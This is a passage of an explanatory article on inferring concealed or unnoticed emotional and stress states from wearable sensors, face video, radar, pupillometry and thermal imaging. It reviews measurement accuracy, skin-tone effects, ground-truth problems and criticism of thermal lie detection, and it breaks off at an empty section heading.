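# Inferring hidden emotional and physiological states from biosensors and microexpressions

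## What does it mean for an emotion to be hidden?

A hidden state is an emotional or bodily state that a person conceals, has not noticed or cannot report. Psychologists, engineers and companies try to infer such states from the body and the face. Sensors on the wrist or chest, and some that work at a distance, record signals such as pulse, breathing and sweating. Cameras record facial movement, including microexpressions, which are very brief expressions that some psychologists think reveal an emotion the person is suppressing. People hope to use these methods to warn a worker whose stress is building, to judge distress in a patient who cannot speak, or to catch a liar.

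Those hopes depend on different claims. A wristband can measure sweating accurately without showing whether the wearer is afraid, and a person can be afraid without lying.

### Feeling, expression and bodily response

*Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli* (2024) notes that most theories divide an emotion into three components: what the person experiences, what shows in their face and behaviour, and what happens in their body. *Physiological and communicative emotional disconcordance in children on the autism spectrum* (2024) gives the example of anger, in which the heart speeds up, the eyebrows furrow and the person thinks furiously about somebody. Researchers measure the experience by asking people about it, usually with a rating scale. They score the expression from video, often in action units, each of which is one visible facial muscle movement, such as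 lowering the brow. They measure the bodily response with sensors.

These measurements are signs of a possible emotion, not the emotion itself. One researcher, replying to the essay *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter (2025), says that a flushed face, balled fists and rising blood pressure point to a possible emotion "as a finger points to the moon". The researcher adds that electrically stimulating a brainstem surgically cut off from the forebrain can produce all these signs, yet nobody could be sure that such a brainstem feels anything.

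Self-report has a better claim, since only the person has access to the feeling. But in the textbook definition the essay sets out, the feeling is again only one component of an emotion. Some researchers reject that definition and reserve the word "emotion" for conscious experience. In their usage, an emotion that nobody feels is a contradiction, and a sensor could at most detect an unconscious "affective state". The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what a company can honestly claim its product detects.

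Inference from one component to another would be easy if all three rose and fell together. Psychologists call this concordance, and they find less of it than the classic theories predict. Michalska and Díaz (2025), in *A Multi-Component Model of Emotion Response Convergence*, report that many studies observed weak convergence or none. Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, likewise saw little evidence of it in earlier experiments. Laulan, Millet and Rimmele (2026), in *Emotional Coherence Under Hypoxia and Aging*, report that laboratory correlations between feelings and signals such as heart rate are usually small to moderate. They also cite a finding that these correlations weaken when people suppress an emotion, which is important for inferring hidden states.

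### Concealed, unnoticed and unreportable states

The 2025 study *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being* defines hiding an emotion through the example of a poker player who keeps a straight face after picking up an unbeatable hand. The player knows what he feels but conceals it. The study distinguishes hiding from masking, in which a person puts on a different expression, such as a smile when sad.

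Hiding an emotion changes a person's expression much more than the feeling itself. The 2022 review *Psychological Resilience* cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which suppression had a large effect on visible expression but no consistent effect on negative feeling. The 2025 review *Controlling unwanted memories* describes an experiment in which people who hid their reactions to a disgusting film felt no less disgust, while the part of the nervous system that mobilises the body became more active.

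An emotion may well produce bodily signals that a sensor can detect even when the face is blank, but the effort of keeping the face blank can also affect the body. A fair test would therefore compare people who are hiding an emotion with people who are keeping an equally blank face but have no particular emotion to hide. Comparing people who are hiding an emotion with people who are relaxed would mix up the effects of the emotion and the effort.

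People can also be unaware of their own stress. An office worker's pulse might climb through an afternoon of deadlines while she sincerely says she is fine. The 2025 research protocol *Geographic environments, daily activities and stress in Luxembourg (the FragMent study)* warns that the stress people perceive may not match their bodies' stress response. Michalska and Díaz use the term "hypo-awareness" for a related pattern in young people, in which bodily arousal is ordinary but reported feeling is muted.

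The most striking evidence that the body can react without the person reporting a feeling comes from patients with electrodes in the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that helps organise responses to threat. Researchers stimulated it on one side in nine patients. According to Emory Health Sciences, only one noticed anything, while in the others heart rate fell and skin conductance rose. Zhang and Winkielman (2026), in *How do Faces Influence Behavior?*, report bodily changes in eight people and say their heart rate rose, but they agree that only one reported fear.

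Bodily arousal can therefore occur without a reported feeling. It is harder to say whether such arousal is an unnoticed emotion, because a current that activates the sweat glands need not produce fear. An experiment by Winkielman and two colleagues comes closer to showing an unnoticed emotion. They showed people happy or angry faces, masked so that nobody would consciously see them. Very thirsty participants drank more after the happy faces than after the angry ones but reported no change of mood. According to the 2012 paper *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence*, the conclusion depends critically on checking that participants could not perceive the faces. Zhang and Winkielman write that strong claims of unconsciousness need careful assessment and replication.

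To test whether a sensor detects unnoticed stress, researchers would have to look only at people who say they are calm, because detecting stress that people would report anyway reveals nothing hidden. If half of these people had, by random assignment, just been through something stressful, the sensor should distinguish them from the other half. The evidence would be stronger if the reading also predicted something later, such as mistakes at work or the person realising an hour afterwards that they had been stressed.

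Infants and sedated patients cannot report what they feel, and some researchers treat their behaviour and physiology as a readout of their experience. The 2023 review *Piecing together the puzzle of emotional consciousness* describes this approach but notes that defensive behaviour is flexible, so it does not map neatly onto one experience. In practice, a researcher can compare events by recording the same baby during a heel prick and during identical handling without the prick, or with and without pain relief. A difference would show that the signal follows the painful event, but what the baby feels would remain an inference. Basing that inference on adults who can talk is risky because, as Michalska and Díaz point out, the nervous system and its links to feeling are still developing in children.

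### Arousal, valence and the autonomic nervous system

Psychologists often describe a person's state by two dimensions before naming it. Arousal is how activated or calm the person is, and valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the state is. Boredom, for example, is low in arousal and mildly unpleasant. Terror and elation are both high in arousal but at opposite ends of valence, so a sensor that tracked only arousal, even perfectly, could not tell them apart.

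Most body sensors pick up the work of the autonomic nervous system, the nerves that regulate heart, sweat glands, blood vessels and breathing without deliberate control. It has two branches. The sympathetic branch mobilises the body for threat or challenge, and the parasympathetic branch supports rest and recovery. Michalska and Díaz set out which signal reflects which:

- Electrodermal activity, the change in the skin's electrical conductance that sweat glands cause, reflects the sympathetic branch. A single response peaks four to six seconds after whatever triggered it.
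- Heart rate variability, the variation in time between successive heartbeats, mainly reflects the parasympathetic branch.
- Heart rate and blood pressure reflect both.

A faster heart rate can therefore mean more sympathetic activity, less parasympathetic activity, or both. Activity in the two branches can change in opposite directions, rise or fall together, or change independently. Even within the sympathetic branch, organs do not always respond together. For example, certain drugs block the rise in heart rate under stress but do not affect the skin response. This is one reason why two working sensors on the same person can give conflicting readings.

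### From a sensor reading to a lie

Suppose an interviewer asks an applicant why she left her last job, and a band on her wrist records a jump in skin conductance. Concluding that she is lying takes four inferences, each with its own assumption.

The reading has to reflect a change in her body, rather than poor electrode contact or a movement of her arm. Researchers clean their data to remove such errors, and this involves judgement. In *A Comparison of Self-Reports and Unobtrusive Multimodal Measures of Stress*, Mazza, Feng and colleagues (2026) discarded every ten-second stretch in which a participant's average heart rate fell below 60 or rose above 100 beats a minute, reasoning that such readings probably came from badly fitted sensors. But those limits describe a resting heart, so some of the discarded readings may have been real responses to stress.

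Then the bodily change has to reflect emotional arousal. The 2026 review *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* notes that a raised heart rate may come from jogging or from facing a maths test unprepared. The applicant may have run up the stairs. Ruling this out requires a record of movement and surroundings, and a baseline from before the question.

Bodily signals can identify an emotion such as fear only if it looks different in the body from equally arousing states, such as embarrassment or anger. Psychologists dispute whether emotions have such fixed bodily signatures. "Stress" sounds like a more modest label, but it also implies more than arousal, because it means that the situation threatens to exceed what the person can cope with. The 2026 paper *A quantitative, multimodal wearable bioelectronic device for comprehensive stress assessment and sub-classification*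 states that stress has no universally accepted quantitative definition.

The last step is to infer the cause of the emotion. Even if she is afraid, her fear does not reveal what she is afraid of, and honest people fear that others will not believe them. We can infer a lie from fear only if liars in this situation are afraid and truthful people are not. If each of the four steps were right 80% of the time, and the errors were independent, all four would be right only about 40% of the time.

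### Ground truth

To train or test a system, researchers need a label for each recording that they treat as the correct answer, called the ground truth. In a memory test, the experimenter knows which answers are right, but according to The Transmitter's essay, researchers have nothing comparable for emotion, so they use stand-ins.

One stand-in for a hidden emotion is the situation meant to cause it. *AnnoSense* (2025) points out that the stress labels in WESAD, a dataset of recordings from wearable sensors, come solely from the experimental task, not from participants' reports. A participant who enjoyed the stressful task would therefore still be labeled as stressed.

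Asking people what they feel has its own problems. In *Translating Emotions to Annotations* (2025), participants' ratings of arousal and valence changed with the video clips they watched, but their heart rate variability and average electrodermal activity did not change significantly. Some participants wondered which emotion the researchers wanted and said this confusion had affected their ratings. Asking can also alter the emotional state being measured. In *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, Kassam and Mendes (2013) gave people a hard maths task designed to make them angry or ashamed, and asked only half of them to report their feelings. Angry participants who reported their feelings had qualitatively different cardiovascular responses from those who did not. Ashamed participants showed no such difference. *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data* (2025) combines self-reports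 with a record of the context, which is sensible but leaves open what to do when the two conflict.

The choice of label can decide which instrument looks best. Mazza and colleagues had 78 students run a simulated rescue at a burning oil rig and randomly assigned them to no, low or high stress, which they induced with shorter time limits and distracting talk. They then trained models to predict each student's condition and scored them with macro-F1, which averages performance over the three groups and is 0.33 for random guessing. Self-reports reached 0.45, while physiology (0.34) and facial movements (0.32) did no better than chance. When the models predicted the students' task scores instead, physiology did better than self-report, correlating with performance at 0.24 compared with zero. However, a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores, and task scores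 are not a direct measure of stress.

Hidden states are harder to verify because the most direct label, the person's own report, is unreliable. When a person denies being afraid and the system flags fear, the recording cannot show which is correct. In a laboratory, researchers can induce the emotion and collect a private report from someone with no reason to lie, but at a border or in an office they usually can do neither. Even a sincere report will be wrong if the person has not noticed the state, and infants cannot report their states at all.

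### Accuracy, sensitivity and false-positive rate

Three figures often appear in claims about these systems. In a hypothetical test of 200 people, 20 are hiding fear.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding fear | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Not hiding fear | 27 | 153 | 180 |

Accuracy is the share of all people the system classifies correctly, 168 (15 plus 153) out of 200, or 84%. Sensitivity is the share of people in the state that the system detects, 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of people not in the state that it flags, 27 out of 180, or 15%.

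Accuracy alone can mislead. A system that never flagged anyone would be 90% accurate here, higher than the system in the table, but its sensitivity would be zero. All three figures also depend on the row labels being correct. If the top row consists of 20 people whom the experimenters told to hide something, then 75% is the rate at which the system detects people following that instruction, whether or not any of them was afraid.

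## How do sensors read the body, worn or from a distance?

A jump in skin conductance on the job applicant's wristband may come from her sweat glands or from a loose electrode. Researchers can settle this far more firmly than a question about her feelings, because they can record her with a better instrument at the same time and compare the results. They check heart readings against an electrocardiogram and sweat readings against a pair of electrodes on the fingers. Movement causes many of the errors, which is a problem because people tend to move when something startles or upsets them.

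### Sweat

Sweat is salty water, which conducts electricity, so current passes through the skin more easily when the sympathetic nerves activate the sweat glands. A typical sensor applies a small, steady voltage between two electrodes and measures the current. Dividing the current by the voltage gives the skin's conductance. If half a volt drives 2.5 microamperes through the skin, the conductance is 5 microsiemens.

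The slow part of the recording, the skin conductance level, drifts over minutes, for instance as the wearer warms up or settles down. The quick part consists of skin conductance responses, which are brief rises above that level that a loud noise, a deep breath or an awkward question can set off. Software separates the two parts and computes the average level, the number of responses per minute and their height. *A standardized validity assessment protocol for physiological signals from wearable technology* (Van Lier, Pieterse and colleagues, 2019) gives 0 to 20 responses a minute as the plausible range, with a threshold of 0.01 microsiemens for counting a rise.

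These responses change faster than the drifting level, but they are still slow. Each one starts about one to three seconds after its trigger and takes a few more seconds to peak. If an interviewer asked a new question every three seconds, the responses would overlap, and it would be hard to tell which question caused which rise.

Finger electrodes are awkward to wear all day, so most wearables measure skin conductance at the wrist, which has fewer sweat glands. Van Lier and colleagues cite an experiment by Payne, Schell and Dawson that recorded both places at once. When a response occurred at the fingers, one appeared at the wrist only 30% of the time, rising to 72% during a stress task. A wristband is therefore much more likely to miss mild unease than a strong reaction.

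According to *A Wearable Device to Measure Bioimpedance and Electrodermal Activity* (Ponce de León, Beltrán and Asiain, 2026), Google's Pixel Watch and Fitbit now measure skin conductance continuously, but their proprietary software filters out the slowly changing level. Google does not release the raw data, so outsiders cannot check how the software treats a loose contact. Ponce de León and colleagues built a wristband that provides raw data, but they have tested it on only one volunteer, in an isolated room with no stimuli.

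### Heartbeats

Each heartbeat begins with a wave of electrical activity that makes the heart muscle contract. Electrocardiography (ECG) measures the resulting voltage through electrodes on the chest. The trace shows a tall, narrow spike at every beat, which software can time to within a few milliseconds.

A watch usually relies on photoplethysmography instead, shining light into the skin and measuring how much comes back. Blood absorbs some of the light, so less returns when a pulse arrives and the vessels swell. The signal is a rounded wave with no sharp spike, which makes it harder to time each beat exactly. The pulse also takes a fraction of a second to travel from the heart to the wrist, and that delay varies slightly from beat to beat.

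Neither problem does much harm to heart rate, which depends on the average interval between beats. An average interval of 800 milliseconds means 75 beats a minute. Heart rate variability is more demanding because it depends on small differences between individual intervals. A common measure is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences between heartbeat intervals. For N intervals, I₁ to I_N:

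RMSSD = √( [ (I₂ − I₁)² + (I₃ − I₂)² + … + (I_N − I_{N−1})² ] / (N − 1) )

Suppose four intervals last 800, 810, 790 and 830 milliseconds. The successive differences are 10, −20 and 40. Their squares are 100, 400 and 1,600, which add up to 2,100. Dividing by three, the number of differences, gives 700, and the square root of 700 is about 26.5 milliseconds.

If the sensor registers only the beat between the second and third intervals 20 milliseconds late, the second interval grows to 830 milliseconds and the third shrinks to 770. The differences between successive intervals become 30, −60 and 60, and RMSSD rises to about 52 milliseconds, almost double. The average interval is still 807.5 milliseconds because the total length of the four intervals is unchanged. A sensor that measures heart rate well can therefore still measure heart rate variability badly.

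Even a perfectly measured RMSSD needs careful interpretation, because breathing affects it. The heart speeds up a little as we breathe in and slows as we breathe out, so people who start to breathe slowly and deeply usually raise their RMSSD, whatever they feel.

### Breathing, skin temperature and facial muscles

An elastic band or patch on the chest or abdomen records breathing as a change in length. Software extracts the rate, depth and regularity of the breaths from this recording. *Skin-Interfaced Flexible Sensors for Continuous Monitoring* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such stretching as a local proxy for breathing. The stretching does not directly measure how much air the person takes in. Speech also disrupts the breathing pattern, so people breathe differently when answering questions than when listening to them.

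Skin temperature is measured with a thermistor, a resistor whose resistance depends on temperature, placed against the skin. When the sympathetic nerves narrow the vessels in the fingers, less warm blood arrives and the fingertips cool, but a draught can cool them too. Zhou and colleagues explain that skin temperature reflects the balance between the heat that deeper tissue supplies and the heat that escapes to the surroundings, and that it follows blood flow only with a delay. The sensor can also warm the skin, since an airtight patch traps heat and a battery adds some. Moving the patch may create a new baseline that looks like a bodily change.

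Facial electromyography records the small voltages that muscle fibres produce when they contract. Researchers stick pairs of electrodes to the skin over the corrugator, which draws the brows together, and the zygomaticus, which pulls up the corners of the mouth. The signal swings rapidly above and below zero, so software takes its absolute value, averages it over short windows and compares the result with a resting baseline.

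The electrodes can pick up contractions too weak to move the skin visibly, which makes them attractive for studying suppressed expressions. Sato (2024), in *Advancements in Sensors and Analyses for Emotion Sensing*, describes a test that recorded faces with electrodes and automated video analysis at the same time. The two agreed, but the video analysis was less sensitive. Video has the advantage that people can forget the camera, whereas an electrode on the brow keeps them aware that their frowning is being measured.

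### How accurate are wristbands?

*Wrist-Worn Sensor Validation for Heart Rate Variability and Electrodermal Activity Detection* (Costantini, Chiappini et al., 2023) tested the Empatica E4, a now-discontinued research wristband. Fourteen people wore it together with chest electrodes to measure heart activity and finger or shoulder electrodes to measure sweating. They rested, then watched frightening film scenes that ended with a sudden scream. They then held a steering wheel and mimed steering, braking and changing gear while watching three driving videos of increasing danger.

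The wristband's average interval between heartbeats matched the ECG closely in every condition, usually differing by less than 7 milliseconds at rest. Its RMSSD agreed only moderately with the ECG while people rested or watched the film, and there was no correlation after the scream or in the two riskier drives. Even at rest, the wristband's RMSSD could be about 15 milliseconds too low or 13 too high, a large error given that RMSSD was 26.5 milliseconds in the worked example.

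These results also depended on repairing the wristband's data, which included only about 52% of the heartbeat intervals. Costantini and colleagues reconstructed the rest from the raw signal with an algorithm and then corrected wrongly detected beats by hand. A product that warns its wearer in real time cannot rely on manual correction.

The wristband's skin conductance readings showed no useful agreement with those from the finger electrodes, although the wristband may not be the only source of error. The finger electrodes, which served as the reference, registered no quick responses in 29% of participants at rest and in 43% during the calmest drive.

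Van Lier and colleagues rated the same wristband more favorably. In their seated stress tests, it measured heart rate and RMSSD acceptably, and the total height of the skin conductance responses revealed a strong, sustained stressor. But they judged the skin conductance result by the group average. A wristband can pass that test even if it misses the reaction in several people, and inferring a particular person's hidden state requires an accurate reading of that person.

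Measurement is even harder in daily life. Dudarev, Barral and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Wearable Technology*, compare measuring the heart with a wearable to weighing yourself while dancing on the scale. They cite a study that used an Empatica device to record each person's skin conductance for 20 hours of daily life. About 78% of the measurements were artifacts, and the researchers could not meaningfully analyze the rest.

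Dudarev and colleagues also reanalysed heart-rate recordings from 53 people who had tried six commercial sensors. They calculated how consistently the devices distinguished people with faster heart rates from people with slower ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Consistency was 0.54 at rest but only 0.37 during walking, and it was just as low during typing, which involves little movement. Consistent readings were not necessarily accurate, since the Biovotion was the most consistent of the six devices across activities but its readings were the furthest from the ECG.

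In a second study, they had ten people wear a Biostrap wristband for about a week and analysed the eight with enough data. They split each person's readings from a given day or night into odd and even ones and checked how well the average of one half predicted the other. The coefficient for heart rate was 0.99 during sleep and 0.82 during waking hours. For RMSSD, it was 0.96 during sleep and 0.10 during waking hours, and the waking result was statistically indistinguishable from no relationship.

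Part of that collapse may be real. The wristband obtained about 14 usable RMSSD readings in a waking period, compared with 70 in a night, so the body had more time to change between daytime readings. Still, a few scattered readings are a poor guide to someone's heart rate variability that day, and daytime stress is what an employer or a therapist would most want to know about.

Skin tone may affect the accuracy of optical sensors, because melanin, the skin's pigment, absorbs light and leaves less for the detector. The evidence on wrist devices is mixed. *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones* (2025) compared 25 people and found similar errors at rest, about 2 to 3 beats a minute in every group. In hard exercise, the average error was 3.5 beats a minute for people with light skin and 16.5 for people with dark skin. But *Influence of skin pigmentation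 on the accuracy and data quality* (2025) tested three wearables during exercise and found that skin tone affected accuracy in only one, by about 1 beat a minute between the lightest and darkest skin. The studies used different devices, and the first had only eight or nine people in each group, so a few individuals could account for much of its gap. Neither result suggests a large problem for someone sitting still with a watch on, but a camera across the room receives less light.

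### Pulse from a video of the face

Remote photoplethysmography applies the same principle without touching the skin. With each heartbeat, blood fills the small vessels of the face, and the skin reflects slightly less light, especially green light. The change is invisible to the eye. In a single pixel, it is often smaller than one step on the 256-level scale an ordinary camera uses to store the brightness of each colour.

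To recover the pulse, software finds the face in every frame, selects areas of bare skin such as the cheeks and forehead, and averages the color of thousands of pixels, which cancels much of the camera's random noise. This gives three numbers per frame, one each for red, green and blue. Plotted over time, they form three wavy lines that combine the pulse with the effects of flickering light and head movement.

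The software next separates the pulse from the other signals mixed with it. A brightening lamp raises all three colours, whereas blood affects green more than red, so combining the colour signals in a suitable way can strengthen the pulse and weaken the rest. According to *Mobile Imaging Solutions for Medical Diagnosis* (2026), the most common technique is independent component analysis, which splits mixed signals into statistically independent sources. The software then discards frequencies that no human heart could produce and looks for the strongest one left.

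The length of the recording limits how precisely this last step can measure the pulse. A plain frequency analysis compares the signal with waves that complete a whole number of cycles during the recording. In 10 seconds of video, 10 cycles correspond to 60 beats a minute, 11 to 66, and 12 to 72, so the method separates pulse rates only in steps of 6 beats a minute. If a question raised someone's pulse from 70 to 73, the measured rate would be 72 both times. A full minute of video gives steps of 1 beat a minute, but it combines everything that happened in that minute into one result.

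If the signal is clean, software can do better by estimating values between the steps or by timing each wave. But at 30 frames a second, frames are 33 milliseconds apart, which is longer than the RMSSD in the worked example. So to measure heart rate variability, the software has to work out where between two frames each peak fell.

*Mobile Imaging Solutions* traces the colour method to Verkruysse and colleagues in 2008. It also describes an alternative that tracks the tiny movements of the head as the heart pumps blood into it. The first version of that alternative had an error of 2.2% compared with ECG. Nodding moves the head much more than a heartbeat does, so it could obscure the signal.

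Face video can measure heart rate very accurately in good conditions. *Facial video photoplethysmography for measuring average and quasi-instantaneous heart rate* (2025) tested a smartphone system on people sitting at rest, most of them young and white. Averages over 10 seconds were within 1 beat a minute of the reference in 99.8% of cases, and averages over 4 seconds were in 94.5%. A plain frequency analysis of 4 seconds of video would measure heart rate only in steps of 15 beats a minute, so the system must have used a finer method.

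*Passive Heart Rate Monitoring During Smartphone Use in Everyday Life* (Liao, Di Achille and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test outside the laboratory. For eight days, phones recorded 8 seconds of face video each time consenting participants unlocked them. The Google team trained a neural network to estimate heart rate and its confidence in each estimate, and discarded low-confidence readings. They then tested the system on 101 people who were not in its training data, using an ECG as the reference. The average error per person was 4.6 beats a minute, or about 6%.

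That error covers only the readings the system kept, which came from 43% of the videos. In a separate laboratory test, the figure was 78%. In daily life it also depended heavily on skin tone:

| Skin tone | Videos with a usable reading | Average error of those readings |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest group | 58% | 5.0% |
| Medium group | 45% | 5.1% |
| Darkest group | 25% | 7.8% |

Liao and colleagues call the measurements equitable because the error stayed below their 10% limit in every group and the groups did not differ by more than a margin they had set in advance. But a phone obtained a reading from people with the darkest skin less than half as often as from people with the lightest. The missed readings have little effect on a daily resting heart rate, which is what the study was measuring, because participants supplied about 230 videos a day. They would be a serious problem for an interviewer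 who wanted the pulse at one particular moment.

In the laboratory, the group with the darkest skin had its largest errors under incandescent light, and the share of usable readings fell from 78% at rest to 62% after exercise. If any rise in heart rate had the same effect, the system would lose more readings during stress, when a stress researcher most needs them. But exercise also causes sweating and heavy breathing, so fear in a person sitting still might lead to fewer lost readings.

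Talking is another difficulty because it moves the cheeks and changes the angle at which skin reflects light towards the camera. Pei, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Video-based Heart Rate Estimation with Angle-guided ROI Optimization and Graph Signal Denoising*, report that speaking and head shaking significantly degrade the readings. Their software measures the angle between each patch of face and the camera to correct for movement, then compares patches to suppress any remaining effects. People speak and move their heads during interviews, so accuracy on silent, seated volunteers is a weak guide to accuracy in that setting.

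Recorded interviews and video calls are also compressed. A codec, the software that shrinks a video file, discards detail that viewers would not miss, such as a pulse in the cheeks. *Spatial Artifact Coherence Determines Codec Robustness in Patch-Based rPPG* (2026) links the damage to how compression errors line up across the face. When software averages patches of the face, errors that differ between patches tend to cancel, but errors that all patches share remain.

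### Radio and radar

A radar transmits radio waves and analyses the echo. Many radars that measure heartbeats transmit a chirp, a signal whose frequency rises steadily. When an echo returns, the transmitter is already at a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance to the reflecting object. Software can then filter out echoes from furniture and walls, which stay still, and analyse the echo from the person.

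The chest moves too little for this distance measurement to detect a heartbeat, so the software uses the phase of the echo, meaning its position within the wave's cycle. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An emotion recognition dataset using millimeter wave radar and physiological reference signals*, give the relationship:

Δφ = 4πΔd / λ

Here Δφ is the change in phase, Δd is how far the chest moves and λ is the wavelength. The factor is 4π rather than 2π because the wave travels to the chest and back. At 60 gigahertz the wavelength is 5 millimetres, so a movement of a tenth of a millimetre shifts the phase by about 0.25 radians, or 14 degrees, which a radar can measure.

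Breathing moves the chest far more than the heartbeat does, which makes the heartbeat hard to detect in radio reflections. Zhao, Adib and Katabi (2016) addressed this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with EQ-Radio, which they described in *Emotion Recognition using Wireless Signals* as the first demonstration of emotion recognition from radio reflections. EQ-Radio analyses the acceleration of the chest instead of its position. For a smooth wave of a given size, acceleration grows with the square of the frequency. A heart rate of 75 beats a minute is five times a breathing rate of 15 breaths a minute, so using acceleration strengthens the heartbeat signal 25-fold relative to breathing.

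EQ-Radio then has to find where each beat starts and ends. In an ECG, each beat has a familiar spike, but the shape of a heartbeat in a radio echo depends on the person's body and posture. EQ-Radio first guesses the boundaries, averages the resulting beats into a template, uses the template to improve the boundaries, and repeats until both stop changing.

Zhao and colleagues tested the heartbeat measurement on 30 people and more than 130,000 beats. The average error in the time between beats was 3.2 milliseconds, less than half a percent of a typical beat. The median error stayed below 8 milliseconds when people sat 10 feet away or turned their backs to the device.

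The emotion test was smaller, with twelve people, half of whom had acting experience. Each sat alone in a room and used memories, music, photos or videos to bring on joy, pleasure, sadness or anger. They reported afterwards when they had felt the emotion, and the researchers collected 400 two-minute recordings from those periods. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The system chose the right emotion 87% of the time when it was trained on the same person it was tested on, and 72.3% of the time when it was trained on the other 11 people.

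A classifier that used ECG heartbeats reached 88.2% and 73.2%, so measuring the heart from across the room reduced accuracy by almost nothing. Most of the remaining errors came from inferring emotion from the body's signals. The comparison does not isolate the heart entirely, because the ECG classifier also used the radio's breathing signal. Some participants also laughed or cried, which changes breathing, and the system may have detected some of that. But most of the emotion was not easy to see. Microsoft's facial analysis software was right only 39.5% of the time on video of the same sessions and tended to label people neutral.

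The system also depended on precise timing. When Zhao and colleagues added random errors of 40 to 50 milliseconds to the timing of the ECG heartbeats, accuracy for a familiar person fell to 44%. Participants' faces often showed little, but nobody had asked them to hide anything. They sat still and did nearly the opposite of what a liar does, trying to feel an emotion as strongly as they could.

*Deep learning framework for subject-independent emotion detection using wireless signals* (2020) tested the idea on 15 participants, feeding both raw radio reflections and the extracted heartbeat and breathing signals into a neural network. Study groups have not grown much since. Cai and colleagues also had 15 participants, all healthy students aged 19 to 25. The students watched 18 emotional film clips with a radar 60 to 90 centimetres from their chests and were told to keep as still as possible.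 The radar's heart rate readings differed from those of a finger sensor by 2.76 beats a minute on average.

The processing kept only heartbeat frequencies between 60 and 108 beats a minute. That range is sensible for a quiet group, but the system would give a wrong heart rate for an athlete with a resting pulse of 50 or a person whose heart was racing at 120.

They then trained a separate classifier for each student to predict whether a film clip had earned a high or low rating. The radar version was right 69.3% of the time for arousal and 62.0% for valence. About 65% of the arousal samples were high, so a program that always answered "high" would have done nearly as well. A fairer score, which gives high and low ratings equal weight, was 63.9%, against 50% for guessing. This may still overstate the radar's accuracy, because the classifier was trained on the earlier part of each clip's final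 minute and tested on the rest, so it could have done well partly by recognising how the student's body behaved during that clip.

Radar accuracy also depends on where the person sits. In *Non-Contact Heart Rate Variability Monitoring with FMCW Radar* (2025), people sat 30 to 100 centimetres from a device. When they faced it, the median error in the average heartbeat interval was about 14 milliseconds. The error rose to 34 milliseconds at an angle of 15 degrees and 44 at 30 degrees, or about 4 beats a minute for a typical pulse. Even from the front, one reading in ten was off by more than 176 milliseconds, enough to turn a pulse of 75 into 61. These errors are much larger than those from MIT, which were small even when people had their backs turned, so the MIT figures may not be typical of radar.

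Hospitals are interested in radar because it doesn't touch fragile skin. *Millimeter-Wave MIMO radar for contactless neonatal heart-rate assessment* (2026) found fairly small heart-rate errors in newborns who lay undisturbed. Simulated drying, suction and listening with a stethoscope reduced accuracy less than a change of posture, which turned the chest away from the sensor. In cars, both the driver and the vehicle move. *A systematic review of non-contact medical IoT systems for physiological biomarker monitoring* (2026) lists an in-seat radar tested on three people. Correcting for motion cut its breathing-rate error during simulated left turns from 1.8 to 0.8 breaths a minute. Other systems in the review were tested on six or ten people.

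### Pupil size and facial heat

Eye trackers measure the pupil with a camera and near-infrared light, which is invisible to the person and does not make the pupil shrink. Software finds the dark disc of the pupil, fits an ellipse to its edge and converts the width from pixels to millimetres. The sympathetic nerves widen the pupil and the parasympathetic nerves narrow it, so it responds to arousal within about a second. The usual features are the change in width from a baseline measured just before an event, and the size and timing of the peak.

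Light changes pupil size far more than emotion or mental effort does. A pupil may measure 2 millimetres in sunshine and 8 in the dark, while an emotional picture or a hard sum typically changes it by less than half a millimetre. Researchers therefore have to match the brightness of whatever they show. Even a glance from a dark wall to a bright window can hide the pupil's response to a question. When the eye turns away from the camera, the pupil also looks narrower than it is.

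A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation skin gives off and converts it into a temperature map. Breathing is easy to find on this map because inhaled air cools the nostrils and exhaled air warms them. *Using Facial Landmark Detection on Thermal Images as a Novel Prognostic Tool* describes a system that locates the nostrils by finding the part of the face whose temperature varies most.

Using facial heat to detect lies is far more contentious. Pavlidis, Eberhardt and Levine proposed it in *Nature* in 2002, on the theory that blood flow around the eyes increases when people are alarmed and warms the skin there. Their data came from an experiment at the US Department of Defense Polygraph Institute, in which army trainees took part in a mock crime and then answered questions. Thermal imaging correctly classified 11 of 12 truthful trainees, compared with 8 of 12 for the polygraph. Both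 methods correctly identified 6 of 8 liars.

The most thorough criticism came a year later in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by advisers to the US government. The institute had tested 30 trainees and dropped five, some for being uncooperative. The *Nature* article covered only 20 of the other 25 and did not explain how those 20 were chosen. It also did not state what pattern of heat counted as a lie. Nobody had checked the method on new data or had it scored by people who did not know who was lying.

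The institute's own analysis was less favorable to the camera. On an index where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the thermal signals scored 0.70, the polygraph 0.88, and the two together 0.92. The National Research Council concluded that the study was "flawed and incomplete" and gave no acceptable scientific support for detecting deception with facial heat. The small sample alone should have discouraged strong claims, since detecting six of eight liars is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 97%.

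Later work did not settle the matter. *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia* reports that studies have generally found warmer skin around the eyes and nose in deceptive participants. But *Thermal Imaging of the Periorbital Regions* (2011) tested the underlying reaction by startling people with an unexpected sound, and found no significant change at the inner corners of the eyes, even in trials where the person visibly jumped. Pavlidis and colleagues had reported that the skin around the eyes warmed within 300 milliseconds of such a sound. Differences between the two set-ups may explain the conflict.

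Panasiti, Cardone and colleagues (2016), in *Thermal signatures of voluntary deception in ecological conditions*, made lying more realistic by letting participants choose whether to deceive another person and, in some rounds, putting their reputation at stake. The temperature around participants' eyes rose only minimally before they responded. Room temperature also warms and cools the face, so a camera would have to distinguish that small rise from these other changes.

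## Does each emotion have its own bodily pattern?

Even a perfect sensor could identify the job applicant's fear only if fear had its own bodily pattern, and psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether it does. Better sensors and more data should eventually make that pattern recognisable if it exists, but otherwise they will measure arousal more exactly without identifying the emotion.

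### Two theories

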